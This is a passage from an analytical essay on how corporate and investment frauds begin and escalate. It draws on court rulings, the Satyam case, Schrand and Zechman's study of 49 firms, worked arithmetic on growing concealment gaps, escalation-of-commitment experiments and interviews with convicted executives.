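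*Cunningham, Trustee of Ponzi, v. Brown et al* (1924), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on investors who got their money out just before the bankruptcy, gives the basic arithmetic of Ponzi's scheme. When an investor brought in $100, Ponzi paid an agent $10 and owed the investor $150, so he was immediately $60 short. In eight months he took in $9.58 million and promised to repay $14.37 million. The Court wrote that he was "always insolvent, and became daily more so, the more his business succeeded".

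Ponzi's intentions in December 1919 are less clear. Mass Moments maintains that he never meant to swindle anybody, and that he put money into risky ventures to catch up once he realized there weren't enough coupons. He also took control of a bank, Hanover Trust, hoping to use its funds to support his company, according to the New England Historical Society's *Charles Ponzi and ‘The Best Show Since the Landing of the Pilgrims’*. A man who hoped to repay people might do these things, and Ponzi was still in Boston when he was arrested in August 1920. But he had already been to jail in Canada for forging a check, so his word isn't very reliable.

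The Supreme Court wrote that Ponzi made no investments of any kind. *Lowell v. Brown* more cautiously found no substantial investments that produced a profit, which is consistent with the risky ventures. Neither finding does much to excuse him, because investors thought their money was going into coupons. He may have believed in the coupon trade when he described it to the first 18 people, but when he paid them, he knew that the money wasn't profit from coupons. If he drifted into fraud, it took him weeks, while the managers who drifted into it at WorldCom took about a year.

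### The cases side by side

The table sets these two frauds beside the earlier cases.

| Case | First known or likely falsehood | Genuine business underneath | Exit plan | Where the money went | How others came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneCoin | Members were mining coins (2014) | None | Discussed before launch | Founders, sales commissions | Commission for recruiting new members |
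| Ponzi | Payouts were profits from coupons (1920) | A real price difference that he apparently never used | None known | Earlier investors, agents | Commission of 10% to 15% |
| Barings | False entries hiding losses (1992) | A bank with real clients | None | Trading losses | Staff made entries that Leeson asked for |
| Daiwa | Bond sales left out of the records (1983 or 1984) | A bank with real clients | Proposed a cover-up after about 12 years | Trading losses | Executives joined after Iguchi confessed |
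| WorldCom | Unsupported revenue entries (1999) and reserve releases (2000) | A large telephone company | By 2002, a plan to write off the false assets | Mostly no missing cash; false profits supported the share price | Orders from superiors, fear of losing jobs |
| Enron | Unclear; possibly a claim to the SEC in 1992 | Pipelines, power plants, energy trading | None for the company; Fastow sold his interest in LJM2 | Bad investments; at least $30 million to Fastow | Fees, bonuses, shares in side deals |
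| Madoff | Backdated trades, perhaps in the early 1970s | Share trading, but none for advisory clients | None known | Earlier clients, the trading business | Staff supplied old prices or processed accounts |
| Theranos | Perhaps a faked demonstration (2006); false claims to Walgreens by 2010 | Research and a working laboratory | None, unless the device worked | Running the company, including Holmes's house and flights | Staff ran the tests; managers dismissed their doubts |
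| FTX | Alameda's account was like any other (2019) | A working exchange | None | Alameda's lenders, investments, property, donations | Engineers wrote software exemptions for a stated trading reason |

OneCoin is the only case where an exit plan is known to predate the first sale. The plans at WorldCom and Daiwa came late. OneCoin and Ponzi's company had no real business producing the returns they promised. Having a real business doesn't prove that a fraud grew step by step, because bankruptcy scammers trade normally at first. But it gives managers something to rescue, and in most of these cases the money covered losses, paid lenders or met running costs.

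The organizers of these frauds also recruited people differently. Greenwood paid strangers to sell OneCoin, who didn't need to know that it was worthless. At WorldCom, FTX and Madoff's firm, a boss asked employees for something that seemed limited at the time, such as an accounting entry for one quarter, a change to the software, or a list of old prices. The employees had already helped by the time they understood what it was for.

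These frauds are famous because they were so large, so counting the rows can't establish that most frauds grow step by step instead of being planned.

### Sorting 49 companies

Schrand and Zechman made the most careful attempt at a count. They sorted 49 American companies by motive and judged that 13 met the legal standard of intent, while the other 36 probably began with optimism.

In 26 of the 36 cases, the main motive was to meet a budget or satisfy investors' expectations, and in six it was to raise the share price before the company sought outside money. In others it was to influence a merger or hide bad decisions. Schrand and Zechman's optimism category also includes managers who knowingly overstate profit a little, expecting next year's results to cover it.

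To check whether the 36 companies were simply unlucky, Schrand and Zechman matched each with a company of similar size in the same industry that had no SEC case. After removing the misstatements from the reported profits, they found that in the first year of misstatement the median profit of the 36 fell by 38% and that of the matched companies fell by 31%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

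At the 13 companies, by contrast, median true profit fell by 143% in the first year, so a typical company went from a profit to a loss. It fell by another 4% in the second year and rose by 13% in the third, but the companies went on misstating their accounts. Someone who was only waiting for a good year might have used the improvement to repair the books, though 13% may have been far too little to make up for the first year's fall.

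At least one executive went to jail in over 45% of the 13 cases, compared with 14% of the 36. This may be partly because greed is easier to prove in court than a lie told to meet a budget.

### Testing for overconfidence

Schrand and Zechman suspected that executives in the 36 cases were unusually confident. Their evidence from the original companies is mixed. In the year before the misstatements began, the median company among the 36 increased its staff by 28%, compared with 11% at the matched companies. The executives also had lower salaries and bonuses than their counterparts. Some economic models predict that a moderately overconfident manager needs less incentive pay to work hard. The two groups of executives were similar in age, gender and education, but those in the 36 cases had been with their companies for less time, the opposite of what Schrand and Zechman expected.

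They then tried two larger samples. One covered 92 hardware and software companies, and they scored each chief executive's overconfidence by how much more he or she earned than the next best-paid executive. One version also included the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. Companies with higher scores were more likely to face an SEC case, although only eight of the 92 faced one. They treated relatively high pay as a sign of overconfidence here, but low pay as a sign of it in the earlier test. The two can be reconciled, since one compares pay within a company and the other compares it between companies, but a theory that fits both results is hard to disprove.

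The other sample had 167 companies with SEC cases and more than 53,000 yearly observations of companies without such cases. Chief executives who were slow to cash in valuable share options counted as overconfident, because they were betting that the share price would keep rising. By this measure, 67% of the companies with cases had overconfident chief executives in the year before the trouble began, compared with 45% of the others. A separate score based on investment, acquisitions and debt gave 61% and 47%.

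The results are consistent with overconfidence, but the score based on investment has another explanation. It distinguished companies with SEC cases mainly because they invested more heavily and bought more businesses. A company that grows by buying others with its own shares, as WorldCom did, needs a high share price whatever its chief executive's personality. Schrand and Zechman controlled for sales growth and profitability, but acknowledged that they couldn't separate overconfidence from weak supervision. Both large samples also combined companies like the 13 with companies like the 36, so they can't show that confidence leads specifically to gradual frauds.

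### Warning signs before the misstatement

A later study by Chu, Dechow, Hui and Wang (2019) looked at the years before companies' first known misstatements, according to *Prevention Is Better Than Cure*, a manuscript on forecasting misreporting. The researchers used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely those accounts are to be misstated. The scores of companies that later misreported had been rising for up to three years beforehand, and many of those companies had often beaten analysts' forecasts in those years.

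This fits the idea that fraud can grow step by step. A manager who beats a forecast by a penny this quarter faces a higher forecast next quarter, and each generous estimate leaves him less room for another. When he runs out of choices the rules allow, he must miss the forecast or break the rules. But companies also beat forecasts because business is good, so a run of successes is weak evidence that any one company committed fraud.

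The manuscript's model is meant to detect escalating fraud as it happens, using Benford's law. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. When people adjust the figures, this pattern tends to shift. A single shift may reflect a legitimate change in accounting policy, so the model looks for deviations that grow from quarter to quarter.

Among companies held out for testing, the model flagged about 91% of those that would misreport a year later and 74% of those three or more years away from misreporting. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the companies that didn't go on to misreport. Of its warnings, 36% were right, and that share would be lower if misreporting were rarer than in the test. For example, if 50 of 1,000 companies were going to misreport, the model would flag about 45 of them and 285 others, so about one warning in seven would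 be right. An auditor could use a warning to decide where to look more closely, but it would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

### How far to trust the three-quarters

The figure of three-quarters describes large listed companies. Schrand and Zechman studied companies that faced SEC cases between 1996 and 2003 and had published data on executive pay. A scheme like OneCoin would probably not have been in the sample, since it had no real business to list on an exchange. They also dropped a fiftieth company, Thor Industries, because a subsidiary's controller had falsified its earnings to hide his own theft from head office. Frauds by one employee, such as Leeson's and Iguchi's, are therefore missing too.

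Motive is also an imperfect guide to how a fraud began, as Enron's place among the 13 suggests. A chief executive who planned from the start to falsify three years of results to meet his forecasts could have been counted among the 36, provided he didn't profit in a way the SEC could recover. Schrand and Zechman relied only on what the SEC chose to publish, and its lawyers had little reason to investigate what a manager hoped for in a year their charges didn't cover.

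Undetected frauds are a bigger problem. The manuscript cites recent estimates that two-thirds of corporate misreporting never comes to light. If that applied here, the 49 cases would stand for 147, with 98 still hidden. If every hidden case were planned for personal gain, only 36 of the 147 (24%) would have begun with optimism. If none were, 134 (91%) would have. Neither extreme is likely. Careful planners may be better at avoiding detection, which would make the true share lower than three-quarters, but many gradual frauds probably stay small enough to escape notice, which would make it higher.

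The SEC's files also omit small misstatements that managers quietly corrected, and these matter more for judging how dangerous a first lie is. Suppose 1,000 managers each overstate profit slightly in the hope of a good year. For 900, the good year comes and they correct the books. The other 100 repeat the overstatement in larger amounts, and the SEC catches a third of them. Its files would contain about 33 small misstatements that all grew into large ones, although 900 of the original 1,000 never did.

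The same gap may make the managers look more overoptimistic than they were, because those whose forecasts came true never appeared in the SEC's files. Schrand and Zechman's matched companies only partly solve this problem, because they had similarly bad years and some may have misstated their accounts without being caught. Companies that overstated their profits, recovered and corrected their accounts would be a better comparison. Some of them may be among the forecasting model's false alarms, but nobody can reliably tell them from honest companies or undetected frauds.

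## Why one false statement makes the next one necessary

In most of the earlier cases, the hidden amount grew from year to year. How fast it has to grow depends on the kind of falsehood and can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### How the gap grows in a Ponzi scheme

Suppose a fund manager has lost $10 million and told nobody. His customers' statements add up to $100 million (L), but the fund has $90 million in the bank (C), so the concealed gap, G = L − C, is $10 million. Let r be the yearly return he reports.

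He reports a return of 10%, but the cash earns nothing. At the end of the year he credits customers with r × L, or $10 million, of profit. L rises to $110 million while C stays at $90 million, so the gap doubles to $20 million. Deposits and withdrawals change L and C by the same amount, so the gap still grows by rL a year. They do affect the next year's growth, because they change L.

If nobody deposits or withdraws anything, the statements will show about $259 million after ten years (100 × 1.1¹⁰). The bank will still hold $90 million, so the gap will be about $169 million, of which only $10 million is the original loss. The other $159 million is gains the manager invented afterwards, and he would have invented just as much if he had lost nothing and still reported 10% a year on idle cash.

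He could keep the gap at $10 million by reporting no profit, but customers might then leave. He could also try to earn what he has promised, which would take a return of about 11% on the $90 million in the first year. In the eleventh year he has to credit customers with almost $26 million, so he would need about 29% just to stop the gap from growing.

### When withdrawals end the scheme

The fraud lasts as long as the bank account can cover withdrawals. In the table, customers make no more deposits, and at the end of each year they withdraw a fixed share of that year's opening balances.

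| Share withdrawn each year | Year in which the cash runs out | Gap at the end of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $424 million |
| 5% | 14 | $187 million |
| 10% | 10 | $100 million |
| 20% | 6 | $51 million |

When customers withdraw little, the fraud lasts longer and can grow much larger. Artzrouni (2009) reached a similar conclusion with a differential equation in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*. Low withdrawals seem to help the organizer, but they leave him owing more later.

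*From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) distinguishes schemes that pay customers a fixed sum each period from schemes that add the profit to their account balances. If customers withdraw exactly 10% a year, the manager's fund becomes the fixed-payment kind. L stays at $100 million, and the gap grows by $10 million a year instead of compounding. Madoff's statements mostly showed growing balances, which helps explain how the total on them grew so much larger than what customers had paid in.

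A panic can end the fraud much sooner. If nobody has withdrawn anything for ten years, the cash covers about 35% of the stated balances, so the manager won't be able to pay if customers ask for more than that at once.

New deposits can delay the collapse. Suppose a manager promises 10% a year, customers' stated balances total $100 million, and customers withdraw 5% a year. To keep $90 million in the bank, he needs $5 million of new deposits in the first year. Because those deposits replace the withdrawals, the stated balances still grow by 10% a year, and so do the withdrawals. By the tenth year he needs almost $12 million. Deposits have to grow as fast as the promised return, and he can't keep finding customers at that rate forever.

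Artzrouni's equation gives the same condition. If the money earns nothing, the fund always runs out when deposits grow more slowly than the promised return, but it can stay solvent when they grow faster, provided the opening deposit wasn't too large. In a rough fit to Charles Ponzi's figures for 1920, Artzrouni estimated that deposits were growing about two and a half times as fast as the returns Ponzi promised. If deposits had levelled off at the $200,000 a day he was taking at the end, his money would have lasted about nine more months.

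A fund can pay out fixed sums for years without being a fraud. Parodi shows that similar payments are sustainable if the fund has enough starting capital, earns real returns and makes investors stay long enough. The manager gets into trouble when he promises more than he earns.

### Borrowing profit from next year

A company can raise this year's profit by taking it from next year, for example by recording some of January's sales in December. The next year then starts without those sales, so the next false boost has to replace them as well as cover any new shortfall.

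Suppose a company has led investors to expect a profit of $100 million every year, but its business is slowly getting worse. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | True profit | Shortfall | Last year's boost to replace | Boost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The four boosts add up to $200 million, but the missing profit is only $100 million, because each boost includes the one before. The boost would grow even if the business stopped declining. With a steady shortfall of $10 million a year, the company would need boosts of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million over four years.

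Stopping also does more damage the longer the fraud runs. If the company stops in the second year, it must report $70 million instead of $100 million, which is a bad year but not a disaster. If it stops in the fifth year, and the business still earns $60 million, it has to report a loss of $40 million. To stop without anybody noticing, it would have to earn $200 million that year.

A company that invents sales, instead of recording real ones early, doesn't reduce next year's sales, so it needs false sales of only 10, 20, 30 and 40 over four years. But the invented customers never pay, so it has to record the money as owed by customers or as cash in the bank. These false assets, and the gap they conceal, grow to 10, 30, 60 and then 100. WorldCom built up false assets in much the same way by recording phone bills as equipment.

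The misstatements in Schrand and Zechman's 36 cases also grew, though far more slowly than in the example. Schrand and Zechman found no steady growth among the 13 cases they called frauds. True profits at those companies fell sharply once and then levelled off, so they may have had to hide about the same amount each year while the total built up.

### When confessing becomes the worse choice

Because the gap keeps growing, a person who wants to keep a falsehood hidden has to add to it. He could instead own up while the amount is small, and whether he does depends on how the punishment changes with the size of the gap.

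*Gambling for recovery* means making a risky bet to win back a loss when somebody else will bear most of the cost if the bet fails. Suppose a trader is hiding a loss from his bank. If he confesses, the punishment hurts him as much as losing that amount himself, up to a limit of 50, because he has only one career to lose and a limited number of years to spend in prison. He can instead make one more bet, with a 40% chance of winning everything back without anyone finding out and a 60% chance of doubling the loss. If the loss doubles, the bank finds out and punishes him on the same scale.

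| Hidden loss | Punishment if he confesses now | Average punishment if he bets | Better for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | Confess |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | Confess |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | No difference |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | Bet |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | Bet |

Suppose the trader's bet has a 60% chance of failing. If he is hiding a loss of 10, a failed bet brings a punishment of 20, so his punishment averages 12. If he is hiding a loss of 40, a failed bet leaves the bank 80 short, but his punishment stops at 50, so it averages 30. In the second case, the bet raises the bank's average loss from 40 to 48 while cutting his average punishment from 40 to 30.

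In *How to lose money in derivatives*, Lleo and Ziemba make the same point about traders who may already have lost a job or a bonus, and add that such traders often sell options, as Leeson did. Better pay contracts may not solve the problem. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi argue that investors have to cut a manager's rewards after poor results to keep him working hard. He then has less to lose from a disaster, so even under the best contract a manager who is doing badly will risk one.

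The period in which confessing is the better choice can be short. The fund manager's gap grows from 10 to 20 to 31, so if he faced the same choice, within two years he would be better off betting than confessing.

Before then, a trader who judged his odds correctly and had only one bet left would confess. If he goes on with a loss of 10, something else must be affecting his choice. He may be too optimistic. If he thinks his chance of winning is 60% when it is really 40%, he expects a punishment of 8 from betting and 10 from confessing, so he bets. Any belief that the odds are better than even is enough to make him bet.

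Another possibility is that admitting even a small loss brings a heavy punishment. Suppose a trader would lose his job for confessing any loss, which adds 15 to the punishment. Admitting a loss of 10 now brings a punishment of 25, while betting brings an average punishment of 21, even at the true odds. A bank that dismisses people for small mistakes therefore gives them a reason to hide those mistakes. Leeson said he hid a colleague's error to save her job.

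The trader may also be able to hide the loss if a bet fails. If he starts with a loss of 10 and can make four bets in a row, doubling each time, he loses all four with a probability of about 13%. His average punishment is then about 6.5, so betting beats confessing from the start. Control over records and a supply of other people's cash probably mattered so much at Barings and Daiwa, and later at FTX, because they let someone survive several failures before anyone noticed.

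### Raju's letter to the Satyam board

B. Ramalinga Raju was chairman of Satyam, an Indian IT services company with about 53,000 employees. On 7 January 2009 he resigned in a letter admitting a fraud of about $1 billion. *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2014), a ruling by India's securities regulator, SEBI, reprints the letter.

Raju wrote that the fraud began as "a marginal gap" between the company's real operating profit and the profit in its books. By September 2008 Satyam claimed 53.6 billion rupees of cash, of which 50.4 billion didn't exist. For that quarter it reported an operating profit of 6.49 billion rupees when the true figure was 0.61 billion, and the difference of 5.88 billion went into the books as more cash. As in a Ponzi scheme, the false balances had to appear to earn returns, so Satyam also claimed 3.76 billion rupees of nonexistent interest on deposits.

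Raju wrote that the fraud also raised Satyam's costs, because the company had to carry extra resources and assets to match the business it claimed to have. This widened the gap between its real and reported profits. He feared reporting poor results because his family owned only a small share of the company, and a buyer could take it over and discover the fraud. He compared his position to "riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten".

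SEBI compared Satyam's books with the banks' own records. The table gives the difference in billions of rupees.

| Date | Cash that didn't exist | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | 1.2 | – |
| March 2002 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| March 2003 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| March 2004 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| March 2005 | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| March 2006 | 27.5 | 6.2 |
| March 2007 | 36.2 | 8.7 |
| March 2008 | 41.2 | 5.0 |
| September 2008 | 50.4 | 9.2 in six months |

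The gap grew every year, though much less smoothly than in the worked examples. Raju said that near the end he tried to fill it with real money, arranging 12.3 billion rupees for Satyam over two years, partly by pledging the family's shares to lenders. This money didn't appear in Satyam's books. In December 2008, Satyam announced that it would buy control of two property and construction companies, both named Maytas, that Raju and his brother ran. The purchase would have replaced false cash with real assets, and Raju hoped that Satyam could delay paying for them. Investors hated the idea, Satyam's New York shares fell from $12.55 to $5.70 in a day, and the company dropped the deal that evening. The lenders then sold most of the pledged shares, and Raju confessed three weeks after the announcement.

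The Quint reported that at his trial, Raju's lawyers called the letter a hoax. But the banks' own figures for 30 September 2008 support its main claim, that 50.4 billion rupees in cash was missing.

Raju's statements about his motives are less well supported. In March 2001, the earliest date in SEBI's table, Satyam's books already showed 1.26 billion rupees in a New York bank account that held 0.06 billion. Raju also claimed that he hadn't benefited financially, but SEBI asked him and four colleagues to explain why they should not give up gains from selling Satyam shares or borrowing against them.

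### Forged records and people who know

Each false figure needs other documents to support it, and these have to agree. An invoice, a ledger entry and a bank statement make three pairs that could contradict each other, and ten documents make 45.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against Satyam counts 6,603 false invoices between 2003 and September 2008. Selected employees entered them through a special "super user" login, which recorded the sales in the accounts but hid them from the heads of the business units, who would have known that their staff had never done the work. Satyam's senior management then had to forge bank statements to make it look as if customers had paid.

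Satyam kept two sets of statements for its New York bank account. The bank emailed the real one every day, and the chairman's office sent a false one each month by internal courier. The accounts staff entered transactions from the daily statements during the month, then had to reverse or add entries until the ledger matched the false statement, which they used to close the books.

Conflicting records threaten a fraud only if somebody compares them. SEBI found poorly forged letters from banks confirming Satyam's deposits. One had the bank's logo on the wrong side, and some of the people who signed them no longer worked for the bank. The auditors also had letters sent directly to them by the banks, with the true balances, but nobody seems to have acted on the contradiction. The SEC (2011) later sanctioned five Indian affiliates of PwC for deficient audits that had allowed the fraud to go undetected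 for years.

Accomplices are harder to control than documents. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of talking in any year. The chance that one accomplice keeps quiet for five years is 77%. With ten accomplices, the chance that all of them do is about 8%. Real accomplices are probably more discreet, because talking would incriminate them, but the risk still rises with every person who knows.

Raju wrote that no board member knew about the fraud, and he named senior employees who he said didn't know either, including V. S. Prabhakara Gupta, the head of internal audit. But SEBI also brought its case against Gupta, and he was a defendant at the criminal trial. Gupta told SEBI that he was a victim of the false accounts and that management had bypassed his department. The other defendants included the former chief financial officer, an assistant manager for invoicing and two partners of the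 audit firm. If Raju wanted to protect colleagues, he may have understated how many people knew.

### People who stop

These pressures make it hard to stop, but not impossible. The company that recorded profit early could have reported its bad second year, and a manager facing the same choice may decide that a poor result is better than another lie.

Some people repay the money, as Madoff did in 1962 when he borrowed enough to cover his clients' losses, though he hid the losses from them. Repayment gets harder as the gap grows. Even if Raju put in all of the 12.3 billion rupees he mentioned, that was less than a quarter of the cash missing from Satyam.

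Satyam may have almost stopped creating false invoices for three months in 2006. The SEC counted $48 million of false revenue in the first three months of that year, $30,000 in the next three, and $29 million in the three after that. But it also found another $58 million of false revenue in that financial year, from 27 invoices entered without the special login, and didn't say in which quarter they fell. If the pause was real, managers could go a quarter without inventing much new revenue. They still had to keep forging bank statements to support the old false cash.

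Others refuse to go any further. At WorldCom, Troy Normand helped with false accounting entries for more than a year, but he wouldn't ask his staff to make the one for early 2002.

Raju and Iguchi both confessed late, when gambling should have looked most attractive. By January 2009 Raju had little left to gamble with, because he had lost the Maytas deal and most of his family's pledged shares. Iguchi expected Daiwa to keep his confession quiet, so he probably thought confessing would do him little harm, however large the loss was.

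## Why people carry on: experiments and offenders' own accounts

In the confession model, a trader who judged his odds correctly would own up while his hidden loss was small, but few people in these cases did. To learn why people carry on, psychologists have run experiments, while criminologists and accounting researchers have mostly asked convicted offenders. Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, but the participants have little to lose. Offenders faced real consequences, which also gives them reasons to shape their accounts.

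### Staw's investment experiment

Campana explained the Parmalat fraud as escalation of commitment, an idea that goes back to a role-playing exercise. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a manager in a company with falling profits. About half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. They then read that over the next five years their division had recovered while the other got worse, or the reverse. Finally, they split another $20 million between the divisions. The other students made only this last decision, after reading that somebody else had made the earlier one.

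Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had made both decisions gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, and 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the first decision. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, describe the usual explanation, that people want to justify what they chose.

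In a later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) pointed out that someone who has suffered a setback can often recover by committing more to the same course. If that fails, he has a bigger loss to recover and the same reason to try again. Leeson's doubled bets fit this description well.

Staw's result doesn't show that the students chose badly, though. Armstrong and colleagues object that the students had too little information to know which division was the better investment, so they could reasonably have backed either one. A division that is losing money may also need more funding.

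In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue that the effect of responsibility also has a simpler explanation, which is people's preferences. Suppose every student gives $13 million to the division he thinks is better and $7 million to the other, whatever has happened and whoever chose first. Students who made the first choice will have picked the division they prefer, so they give it $13 million. Perhaps half of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other division, so on average they give the division chosen first $10 million. The responsible students seem to be putting in more money to justify their first choice, but they are only following their preferences.

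The same problem affects the study of fraud. An executive who makes a first false entry has shown that he is willing to make one, so he may make the next because he is still willing, not because the first one trapped him.

### Attempts to repeat it

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating Staw's experiment. Singer and Singer (1986) tested people who had made the first choice and then received bad news, the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. These participants either kept their support at about the same level or reduced it.

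Armstrong and colleagues changed the setting to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. Students reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad news and about 55% after good news. In five of the seven comparisons, students reinvested less after bad news, although the differences were small. They studied only students who had made the first choice, so they could not test whether responsibility mattered.

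Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, used Staw's original wording with 365 Polish speakers and found that people simply put more money into the more promising division. They left out a step in which Staw's students briefly explained their first choice in writing, because writing an explanation could also make people remember the choice better. But if escalation comes from the wish to justify a decision, they may have removed part of what causes it.

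The most recent replication attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their methods and predictions in advance.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues gives Staw more support. It pooled decades of studies and found that people responsible for a losing course of action put more into it on average. A pooled average is more reliable than any one study, but it doesn't correct flaws that the studies share, and it will be too high if journals favored positive results.

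The tendency therefore seems real in some conditions but too unreliable to explain a fraud by itself. Campana accurately says that Tanzi escalated his commitment to Parmalat, but the experiments don't show that Tanzi did so because he felt responsible for the earlier decisions.

Escalation may also wear off. *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (McCain, 1986), an experiment with 100 business students, suggested that people invest more at first and then begin to withdraw as failures continue. A fraud could interrupt this process by hiding the failures. When a project fails openly, other people ask about the bad news. Madoff knew the truth, but his clients were pleased with their statements every year and nobody made him account for it.

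### Small steps and bigger lies

The students in Staw's experiment made bad investments at worst, and none had to deceive anyone. Other researchers have tested whether small dishonest acts lead to larger ones.

In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues gave people repeated chances to cheat for money. For some participants the temptation grew gradually from round to round, and for others a large temptation came suddenly. The first group cheated more. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. The effect was weaker in people who were concentrating on avoiding mistakes.

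In a 2016 study of repeated lying by Neil Garrett and colleagues, participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When participants could gain by misleading the partner, their lies grew over the session. The researchers scanned some participants' brains and found that the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as the lies continued. The more the response dropped, the more the next lie tended to grow. We would expect this if people get used to lying, but the amygdala responds to many things, so the scans can't show that the participants were feeling less guilt.

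Both experiments used ordinary volunteers and small sums. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues, 2020) studied people closer to the real decision, namely Dutch controllers, the senior accountants who oversee a company's books, and managers studying for executive MBAs. Some first had to decide whether to break a minor rule on marketing items, when doing so could not hurt investors. The researchers also varied the chief financial officer in the story, who was either kind to employees and relaxed about earnings or the reverse. Participants then decided whether to misreport the company's earnings.

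Participants were willing to misreport for the friendly chief financial officer whether or not they had faced the minor rule first. Under the unfriendly one, a minor violation did not make misreporting easier. If this is right, an accountant may falsify figures more readily to help a boss he likes than to satisfy one he fears, and he may do so without breaking smaller rules first.

The researchers also gave the same situations to auditors, who saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer was unfriendly, even though the accountants were less ready to cheat for an unfriendly one. The small first step did not affect the auditors' judgement.

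This is a reason not to assume that small steps always matter, but it doesn't refute Welsh and colleagues. Their participants cheated for themselves, whereas the controllers were asked to help a company. Rose and colleagues also note that the participants who broke the minor rule may have cared less about rules to begin with. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised the same problem of preference about Staw's students.

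### What a laboratory lie leaves out

A participant who lies about a jar of pennies can tell the truth in the next round without consequences, because the partner will not compare the two answers and no bank statement has to match them. Raju could not do this at Satyam, because an honest balance sheet in 2005 would have exposed the false one from 2004. The experiments therefore leave out the need to keep hiding a gap in the accounts, which the earlier cases suggest was the strongest reason to go on.

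The experiments also last only an hour or so, and participants risk nothing worse than embarrassment. A real offender has years to reconsider, but also stands to lose a career and family and may go to prison. Most of the experiments leave out coworkers too, although Rose and colleagues did include a boss.

These limits make the experiments more useful in one respect. If lies grow even when nobody has to protect an earlier lie, habit has some effect of its own. But the experiments don't show how large that effect would be compared with the pressure to cover a growing gap, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to measure this.

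### Embezzlers and their reasons

The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed prisoners who had taken a position of trust in good faith and later used it to steal. In *Other People's Money* (1953) he concluded that embezzlement requires three conditions. The person has a *non-shareable problem*, a financial difficulty he feels he can't tell anyone about. He realizes that he can solve it secretly by abusing his position. And he describes the act in a way that lets him still think of himself as trustworthy, most often as borrowing.

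For example, a bookkeeper with gambling debts could ask her employer for a loan, but she is ashamed of the gambling and afraid of losing her job. She controls the petty cash, so she takes $500 and tells herself she will put it back on payday. If she had felt able to tell someone about the debt, she would probably have had other ways to pay it.

Cressey's idea fits Leeson and Iguchi well, since each had a loss he thought he couldn't admit. It fits WorldCom less well, because dozens of people in several departments knew about the problem with line costs. Suh, Sweeney and colleagues make a similar criticism of later accounting research in *Boiling the Frog Slowly*. They argue that the *fraud triangle* of pressure, opportunity and rationalization, which researchers developed from Cressey's conditions, puts too much weight on one person's weak morals and too little on the people around him.

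A *rationalization* is a reason people give themselves to make a wrong act seem acceptable. In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five types, which they called *techniques of neutralization*. They were writing about juvenile delinquents, who they thought mostly accepted society's rules and needed a way to set them aside. All five techniques have close parallels among executives.

- *Denial of responsibility* means saying that one had no choice. One of the executives whom Suh and colleagues interviewed disliked reporting estimated sales but said that he "really didn't have a choice".
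- *Denial of injury* means saying that nobody was hurt. Another interviewee said his first improper adjustment was not a big deal.
- *Denial of the victim* means saying that the victim deserved it or should have known better. A chief accounting officer whose company ran something like a Ponzi scheme said that sophisticated investors could have found the warnings in the footnotes.
- *Condemning the condemners* means attacking the people who object. An executive who points to worse accounting elsewhere is doing something similar.
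- *Appeal to higher loyalties* means putting a smaller group first. Leeson said he was protecting a colleague's job.

Sykes and Matza thought such reasons usually come before the act and make it possible. Cressey thought the same of the embezzlers he studied. But all three had to rely heavily on what people said afterwards, which could equally have been an excuse.

### Interviews with convicted executives

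Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed and corresponded with dozens of convicted executives, including Madoff, for *Why They Do It* (2016). He found little sign that they had carefully weighed the gains against the risk of punishment. He thinks most acted on intuition and felt little about the harm because they never met the people they were harming. Suh and colleagues cite his further argument that executives tend to see their own conduct in a good light while the deception lasts, because they keep getting praise and good results.

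Suh and colleagues studied a narrower group in more depth. They found 244 accounting fraud cases that the SEC had published between 2000 and 2006, of which 189 included allegations against finance executives. They obtained contact details for 104 of these executives, and 13 agreed to talk. All were American men, and their companies had average annual revenue of more than $8 billion. Five had cooperated with prosecutors and avoided prison, and the other eight had gone to prison for up to six years. The interviews took place between 2011 and 2016 and lasted from just under two hours to more than three.

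The researchers sorted the accounts into five themes.

| Theme | Executives | How they said they became involved |
|---|---|---|
| Following social cues | 3 | Aggressive accounting was already normal at the company, which rewarded it |
| Conforming or complying | 6 | They had doubts but gave in to a boss or colleagues |
| Loyalty to a close group | 2 | They put the group's goals above outside rules |
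| Deliberate choice | 1 | He judged that he could get a small change past the auditors while the company recovered |
| Disordered systems | 1 | He was trying to repair unreliable records and delayed writing off losses |

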